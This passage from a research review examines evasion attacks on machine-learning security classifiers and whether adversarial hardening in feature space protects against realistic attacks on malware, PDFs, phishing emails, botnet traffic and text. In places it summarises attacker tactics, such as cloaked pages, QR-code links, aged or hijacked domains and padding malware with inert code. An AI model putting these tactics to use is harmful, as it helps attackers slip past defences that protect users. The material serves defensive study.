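Later studies found more incidents by searching more broadly. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) retrieved 254 attacks from 2018 to 2024 using keywords such as "attack" and a measure of text similarity. It also used 26 documented scenarios from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems. The difference between 8 and 254 reflects the search terms more than a rise in evasion, since "attack" covers much more than changing an input to get a wrong label. *Abuse Risks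 are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) linked 320 incidents in the same database to 47 AI vendors, to compare them with what the vendors' policies ask people to report. That comparison doesn't show how many incidents involved evasion.

The database depends on reports from journalists, users and researchers. A chatbot that insults a customer is easy to notice and makes a good story. A fraudulent payment that a bank's model classified as normal may never become public, and the bank may not know why the model failed.

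In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 people, practitioners reported some evasion and poisoning attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients against network intrusion detection, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than a new search for incidents.

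### Why optimised attacks may be missing from the record

Attackers may already use optimised attacks that defenders fail to recognise. They may also not need them while simpler methods, such as blurring logos, still work. In that case, the lack of incidents would reflect how much effort each kind of attack currently takes, which can change.

Computing the attack may not be the expensive part. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, has said that the main expense is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark. An attacker pays for such a tool once. If building it costs F and each of N attacks earns G and costs c, the total profit is

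N(G − c) − F.

A tool that costs $50,000 to build and earns $5 per attack after other costs pays for itself after 10,000 attacks. If automation cuts the cost of building it to $5,000, the tool pays for itself after 1,000. Language models that can rewrite code are likely to reduce the building cost, and perhaps also the cost of making each attack different.

Attackers can also optimise without gradients, as Xu and colleagues did with malicious PDFs. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), an attacker could replace the gradients in the paper's attack with random choices. So even if nobody computes gradients, attackers may be doing more than guessing.

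Different evidence would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Possible test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders miss optimised attacks | Plant known examples among real inputs, then have analysts check a random sample of everything the detector passed | Analysts overlook the planted examples, or find real ones that the detector had rated clearly benign |
| Cheaper methods still work | Block a cheap method on some services and leave similar services unchanged | Attackers switch to costlier changes, or move to the unchanged services |
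| Optimised attacks cost too much | Track the price of evasion tools and the working time they require | Optimised attacks appear as the costs fall |

The age of web domains gives some evidence of how attackers respond when an easy method stops working. Phishers used to send their emails around the time they set up a site, and security products began to treat new domains as suspicious. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, examined 5,181 malicious emails that had passed the commercial filters of five companies between January and October 2024 and that employees then reported. Of these, 1,551 led to a working fake login page. The median time between registering the domain and sending the email was about 24 days.

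An attacker can't set a domain's age freely, but can raise it by waiting, which takes time and little money. Some attackers avoid the wait by taking over a small business's website, which already has an old domain. Others leave the features alone and prevent the filter from examining the page. They put the link in a QR code, which the victim opens on a personal phone, or show a harmless page to any visitor that looks like a security scanner.

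The 24-day figure is consistent with the idea that attackers make a change once they need it and it costs little. But the emails had already passed filters that often penalise new domains, so older domains would be overrepresented even if phishers had not changed their habits. To separate the two effects, researchers would also need the domain ages for the emails that the filters blocked.

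## Whether the assumption is a safe worst case

Most real attackers can't change features arbitrarily, but assuming that they can might still be a sensible precaution. A model that withstands an impossibly strong attacker should also withstand a weaker, real one. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The tested perturbations include every perturbation that a real attacker could produce.
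2. A model that resists every perturbation in a set also resists every perturbation in any part of that set.
3. The model therefore resists real attackers.

Let P be the set of tested perturbations and Q the set that a real attacker could produce. If Q lies inside P, then

min g(x + δ) over Q ≥ min g(x + δ) over P,

because an attacker with fewer options can't reach a lower score. If no perturbation in P brings the score below zero, none in Q does either.

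The second premise is therefore sound, but it requires the model to resist every perturbation in P. An unsuccessful run of an attack program shows only that one search found no perturbation that fools the model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 published defences that later work found to be weaker than first reported. They also describe "hardness inversion", in which a model appears more robust against a stronger attacker. Since the stronger attacker could copy the weaker one, such a result means the search missed attacks that work.

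### Too small with a budget, too large without one

Whether the first premise is true depends on the perturbation budget, because a budget can leave real attacks outside the tested set. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, point out that an attacker can add many instructions that do nothing, which may change the features a lot while the malware still works. A tight budget would exclude this attack from the tested set.

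The premise can fail even for images, where an attacker who edits the file controls every pixel. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for the handwritten digits in MNIST, a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel. The attack could change background pixels by any amount but left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle, needed no knowledge of the model and typically found an error within six queries.

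A larger budget doesn't solve this problem. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares distances between MNIST images. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved a picture of a 4 by an L2 distance of 4.8, and it was still clearly a 4. But the dataset contains a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart, so an L2 budget of 4.8 would require a model to give both the same label. The images from the background attack were even further from their originals, so a budget that included them would also include pictures of other digits.

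If no budget limits the attacker's changes, the first premise is true as long as each feature's allowed range is wide enough. But the attacker can then copy a legitimate object's feature vector, so a detector can pass the test only by labeling every possible vector malicious, which makes it useless. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to choose threat models in which neither side has a practical strategy that always wins. An attacker with all three freedoms and no budget limiting the changes has such a strategy.

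A defender can avoid both problems by choosing the tested set to fit the domain. For example, the defender could hold constant the features that malware needs to work and let the others vary without limit. The set would then include very large changes but not every legitimate vector. The first premise would be plausible, but only because the defender had found out what attackers can and can't do.

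### When an attack on features succeeds

The test can also make a model look weaker than it is. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a successful attack on features guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can produce the perturbations.

In one example, Tong and colleagues made a second version of the PDF malware detector PDFRate that records only whether each feature is zero. The mutation attack by Xu and colleagues, which edits real files, got 98 of 100 test files past the ordinary version and none past the second. An attack that changed feature vectors directly still found evasions of the second version. Because that version already stopped every file from the mutation attack, retraining on those evasions couldn't improve its resistance to that attack, but it did lower detection when the detector had to keep false alarms very rare.

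Other attacks later got some files past the same detector, so the evasions in feature space weren't necessarily false alarms. But a defender with only the feature-space result couldn't have known whether an attacker could build the corresponding files.

### Safety margins and toy games

A defender may also allow for more than today's attackers can do because future attackers may have better tools. For instance, a detector that relies on attackers only adding content is at risk once tools can hide features too. This is a good reason to leave a margin, but the margin has to cover the changes attackers might learn to make. A somewhat larger L2 budget allows slightly bigger changes to every feature, yet it may still exclude very large changes to a few features, which a new tool could make.

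Goodfellow defends budgets for a different reason. To measure accuracy on an unusual picture, a researcher needs to know its correct label, and asking people to label every attacked picture is slow and expensive. If the picture is close enough to one with a known label, the researcher can assume that it has the same label. The budget should therefore be as large as possible without changing the correct label, even if a person would notice the perturbation.

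Goodfellow calls this a "toy game" that is useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but says it doesn't model real-world security. Researchers hoped that a simple solution to the game would also work on inputs that are hard to label, but by 2018 this hadn't happened. The best defences came from optimising the game's score, and they failed outside the norm ball, the set of inputs within the budget. Even defences with mathematical proofs were proved only for a particular norm. Goodfellow's argument is a reasonable case for studying the game, and it doesn't depend on the first premise, but it doesn't support using a good score as evidence that a product is secure.

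Goodfellow also co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, which sets a stricter standard for research that claims to improve security. They call for at least one realistic example for every set of rules, and distinguish five degrees of freedom for the attacker.

| What the attacker may submit | Choice of starting object | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change that nobody can detect | No | No compelling example found |
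| Any change that preserves the content | No | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks or sounds genuine | Yes | A command to a voice assistant, hidden in an advertisement |
| Anything that carries a required content or payload | Yes | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | Yes | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Most of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed assume an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. This assumption is closest to the first row, the only row without a convincing example. People watching an illegal stream will put up with obvious cropping, so the pirate doesn't need a subtle change. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Malware authors have no reason to start from a random existing program or to stay close to it in the defender's feature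 space.

An attacker who can choose the starting object may not need to perturb it. The attacker can instead submit ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call a test set attack. If a defence raises the error rate on such inputs from 5% to 10%, the attacker needs an average of 10 attempts instead of 20. Goodfellow adds that after finding an error, the attacker can submit the same input every time.

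Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that causes more errors on ordinary inputs should be presumed to make a system less secure. Goodfellow disagrees in a separate note in the same paper, arguing that it matters more how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error than how many inputs cause one. Designers should also consider how often attacks will happen. If a fraction q of inputs come from attackers, a defence improves overall accuracy when

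q × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − q) × (accuracy lost on other inputs).

For one defence on ImageNet, the break-even point was q = 7.1%, so the gain under attack was about 13 times the loss on ordinary inputs. This is a sensible way to weigh the two, but the gain was measured against attackers who stay within a budget. If real attackers exceed that budget, the break-even point could be quite different.

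### Hardening PDF detectors

If the worst-case argument is right, training a model to resist arbitrary changes should protect it against attacks on real objects. Researchers can test this. Adversarial training, also called hardening, looks for the parameters θ that

minimise the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S ],

where L is the loss, y is the correct label and S is the set of perturbations that the simulated attacker may use. The assumption of arbitrary change is a choice of S.

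Tong and colleagues compared two ways of hardening PDF detectors. In one, they ran the mutation attack on 40 malicious files, added the results to the training data with the label "malicious", retrained the detector and repeated the process. In the other, they used a feature-space attack that starts from a malicious vector x⁰ and minimises

g(x) + λ‖x − x⁰‖₂².

This attack can change any feature, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the original. The attack picks features at random and changes each one if that lowers the total, stopping when no single change lowers it further. Tong and colleagues then ran the mutation attack on 100 new files. The table gives the percentage of files that each detector still caught. SL2013 is an earlier version of Hidost.

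| Detector | No hardening | Mutation attack | Feature-space attack | Feature-space attack with conserved features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFRate, ordinary | 2 | 96 | 100 | Not applicable |
| PDFRate, zero or nonzero | 100 | Not needed | 100 | 100 |

Training on arbitrary changes therefore worked completely for one vulnerable detector and only partly for two others. The last column shows the results when Tong and colleagues stopped the simulated attacker from changing conserved features, which can't change on their own without breaking the malware. An example is the path to a script that runs when the document opens. The researchers found eight conserved features in SL2013, seven in Hidost and four in the second version of PDFRate.

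The toy app detector suggests why holding even a few features fixed can matter so much. The smallest attack on its features removes the permission to send text messages, so retraining would teach the detector to flag an app with no features. The attack that works keeps the permission and adds every other feature, and retraining would never include it. If the simulated attacker has to keep the permission, it looks for evasions among apps that could still do harm.

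Conserved features aren't necessarily the best for telling malicious files from ordinary ones. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to reduce SL2013 to eight features, only three were conserved. A detector that used only the eight conserved features stopped the mutation attack every time but raised too many false alarms to be practical.

Hardening reduced accuracy only slightly as measured by the usual summary, AUC, which stayed at about 99% or higher. But feature-space hardening significantly lowered Hidost's detection rate at false positive rates below 1%, the range where a mail server that scans millions of attachments would have to work. Protecting the conserved features reduced the loss in detection for SL2013 and the second version of PDFRate.

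The strongest evidence for feature-space training comes from tests with attacks that the defender hadn't prepared for. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, defeated most of the detectors hardened on the mutation attack, often evading them every time. Detectors hardened in feature space with conserved features caught every MalGAN example. For another attack, Tong and colleagues rewrote names such as /JavaScript in a numerical code that PDF readers decode but the detector's software did not. The ordinary PDFRate caught 30% of these files after training on the mutation attack and 100% after feature-space training.

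These results support the argument from ignorance about future attackers, because a simulated attacker with more freedom prepared the detectors for a wider range of real attacks. But part of the advantage may come from the number of examples, because the mutation attack supplied variants of only 40 files, while the feature-space attack needed so little computation that it could be run on far more. Tong and colleagues also ran MalGAN only on feature vectors, although they argue that its additions would be easy to make in real PDFs.

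### Three tasks, three results

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on text, botnet traffic and Windows malware in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022). Using unrealistic attacks in place of realistic ones would save a lot of time. For malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while the realistic attack, AIMED, took 45.3 seconds because it builds each file and runs it in a sandbox.

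For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which changes letters and might turn "poorly" into "pKorly", and the realistic one was TextFooler, which replaces whole words. For botnet traffic, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the unrealistic PGD with the realistic FENCE, which changes features together so that they still satisfy the rules of network traffic. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack, with performance on unattacked data in brackets, measured by AUC for botnet traffic and accuracy for the other tasks.

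| Task | No hardening | Unrealistic hardening | Realistic hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% (83.7%) | 9.3% (83.4%) | 17.7% (80.5%) |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% (81.0%) | 19.2% (77.1%) | 43.2% (78.5%) |
| News topics | 16.1% (89.6%) | 17.3% (89.8%) | 26.1% (89.9%) |
| Neris botnet | 0% (97.5%) | 100% (97.3%) | 100% (96.6%) |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9% (63.5%) | 100% (63.5%) | 100% (59.6%) |
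| Virut botnet | 70.8% (80.0%) | 100% (78.8%) | 100% (71.9%) |
| Windows malware | 76.3% (90.6%) | 76.8% (90.6%) | 95.2% (91.2%) |

Training on unrealistic examples protected the botnet detectors completely, helped the text classifiers a little and did almost nothing for the malware detector. None of PGD's botnet examples obeyed the known rules, so examples can be useful for training even if no real traffic could produce them. The PGD examples also lowered performance on unattacked traffic less than the realistic examples did.

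For malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried hardening with MoEvA2, the evolutionary attack. All of its examples obeyed the rules for feature values, but accuracy under AIMED was 75.8%, slightly lower than without hardening. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. For text, using four times as many DeepWordBug examples didn't help either.

The three results are not equally strong evidence. AIMED produced working files, whereas FENCE changed only feature vectors. The perfect scores for botnets therefore show that training on unrealistic attacks can replace training on constrained ones in feature space, but not that it stops real botnet traffic. The Rbot detector also ranked botnet traffic above normal traffic only 63.5% of the time, so it was a poor detector even without an attacker. For text, the labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" are debatable.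 A spelling checker caught most of DeepWordBug's changes and few of TextFooler's, but human judges in other studies found that TextFooler often changes the meaning.

### When a substitute works

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help if they resemble realistic ones in three ways: they move in a similar direction, go a similar distance and change the same features. They measured direction by cosine similarity,

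cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖₂‖b‖₂),

which is 1 for two perturbations in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. In the toy app detector, removing the permission is the perturbation (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the working attack is (0, 1, 1, 1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.

The distance an attack moved an input was measured relative to the input's distance from the nearest benign example that the model classifies correctly, so a value of 1 means the two distances are equal.

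| Task | Cosine similarity | Distance, unrealistic | Distance, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, two datasets | 0.89–0.92 | 0.78–0.90 | 0.80–0.84 |
| Botnet traffic | 0.88–0.97 | 0.06–0.13 | 0.09–0.54 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.01–0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware row shows the dilemma about budgets in real data. On average, AIMED moved a file about 42 times the distance to the nearest benign file. A budget sized for small attacks would exclude AIMED's changes, and one large enough to allow them would include real benign files. A few extreme files may account for much of this average, but the difference from the other attacks is very large.

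Direction and distance don't fully explain how much training on unrealistic examples helps. The two text attacks were about as similar in direction as the two botnet attacks, and generally closer in distance, yet this training helped much less for text. One likely reason is that TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so many of them lay in areas the training examples didn't cover. For the Neris botnet, both attacks relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. Once training had made a model robust to changes in that feature, FENCE had few other ways to succeed.

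A defender needs some realistic examples, such as past attacks, to check these conditions. A small sample might be enough to decide whether an attack that takes less compute is a good substitute, which would still save most of the compute needed for realistic training. But the sample only represents the attackers who produced it.

### Learned constraints for Android malware

In *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022) developed an intermediate method for Android. Their software learns from real apps which features tend to occur together. When the simulated attacker adds a feature during training, the software also adds the features that depend on it, as long as the total stays within an L1 budget.

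Bostani (2025), in *Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, reports results on about 152,000 apps, using an attack by Pierazzi and colleagues that transplants code from benign apps. Against a neural network with Drebin features and a budget of 30 added features, accuracy under attack was 51.6% without hardening, 83.4% after training on unrealistic changes and 92.7% after training with the learned constraints. Training on unrealistic changes alone therefore gave most of the improvement. Accuracy on unattacked apps was nearly the same in all three cases, at 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.3%.

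The constraints reduced accuracy more clearly on newer apps, from 2020 to 2022. Without an attack, the network with learned constraints was 85.2% accurate, compared with 89.1% for the unhardened one. It was still the most robust, with 80.2% accuracy under attack, but some of the learned dependencies may have been patterns specific to older apps.

A second experiment tested whether training a detector on some real edits protects it against others. Bostani trained a linear detector on attacks that used some of the available transplants, then attacked it with those same transplants and with the full collection. Accuracy on unattacked apps was 96.6% or 96.7% in every case.

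| Training examples | Number | Retraining time | Accuracy, familiar transplants | Accuracy, all transplants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real apps | 500 | 31 hours | 95.6% | 5.0% |
| Vectors with learned constraints | 500 | 4 minutes | 94.2% | 20.8% |
| Vectors without constraints | 500 | 3 minutes | 83.2% | 14.8% |
| Vectors with learned constraints | About 10,000 | 26 minutes | 100% | 82.9% |
| Vectors without constraints | About 10,000 | 16 minutes | 85.4% | 37.4% |

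The detector trained on real apps was nearly useless against unfamiliar transplants, even though every training example was realistic. Bostani and colleagues report an improvement of 77.9% for their method, the difference between 82.9% and 5.0%. But their method used 20 times as many examples, as well as a different kind of example. With 500 of each, the difference is about 16 points. The ability to train on many examples is still an advantage of feature-space training, since 10,000 real apps would have taken weeks to produce.

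Increasing the number of unrealistic examples also helped in Bostani's experiment, raising accuracy from 14.8% to 37.4%, but it made no difference in Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware test. The two results are compatible if extra examples help only when they resemble the real attack. Both attacks in Bostani's experiment add features to Android apps, while PGD and AIMED, the attacks in Dyrmishi's test, had little in common.

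*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) also reports that malware detectors retrained on feature-space attacks didn't become highly robust against attacks on real objects, and that retraining on one real attack didn't always protect against another. A defender needs examples that are both possible and varied, which neither unlimited changes to features nor a single realistic attack reliably provides.

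### Training on everything an attacker can do

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, recommend training on all the changes attackers can make and no others. They warn that hardening against other changes can lower accuracy and even make a model more vulnerable to real attacks. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware test, the loss from unrealistic training was less than one percentage point, so the main danger there was a false sense of security.

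AutoRobust hardens a commercial antivirus product's model, which classifies reports of what a program does in a sandbox. An attack program learns by trial and error which entries in a report to change. It can add entries of any kind and replace most existing ones, but it can't remove any. If it renames a file, it changes the name everywhere in the report. At first the attack almost always succeeded, but after several rounds of attack and retraining it almost always failed.

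AutoRobust edits the reports directly but allows only changes that an attacker could produce by modifying the program. Editing the reports took 45 hours, whereas building and running every modified program would have taken about seven years on the researchers' equipment. Defenders can use this shortcut because, unlike attackers, they don't need a working program, only the features it would have. The time saved is a good reason to train in feature space, and doing so doesn't require allowing arbitrary changes.

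Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also offer a guarantee. If the best possible attacker with a given set of edits succeeds with probability 1 − p, the model is robust to those edits with probability p. This is true almost by definition, but a program that learns by trial and error may not be the best possible attacker. The list of edits also excludes changes to the source code, which many malware authors can make. The first premise therefore has to be checked for each kind of attacker, even when every edit on the list is realistic.

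Defenders can also change the features. Gimenez and colleagues (2025) argue that defenders should solve the problem in the feature mapping. They prove that any robust malware detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier applied to some suitable set of features, so the hard part is finding those features. In Tong and colleagues' second version of PDFRate, recording only whether each feature was zero raised resistance to the mutation attack from 2% to 100% without any adversarial training.
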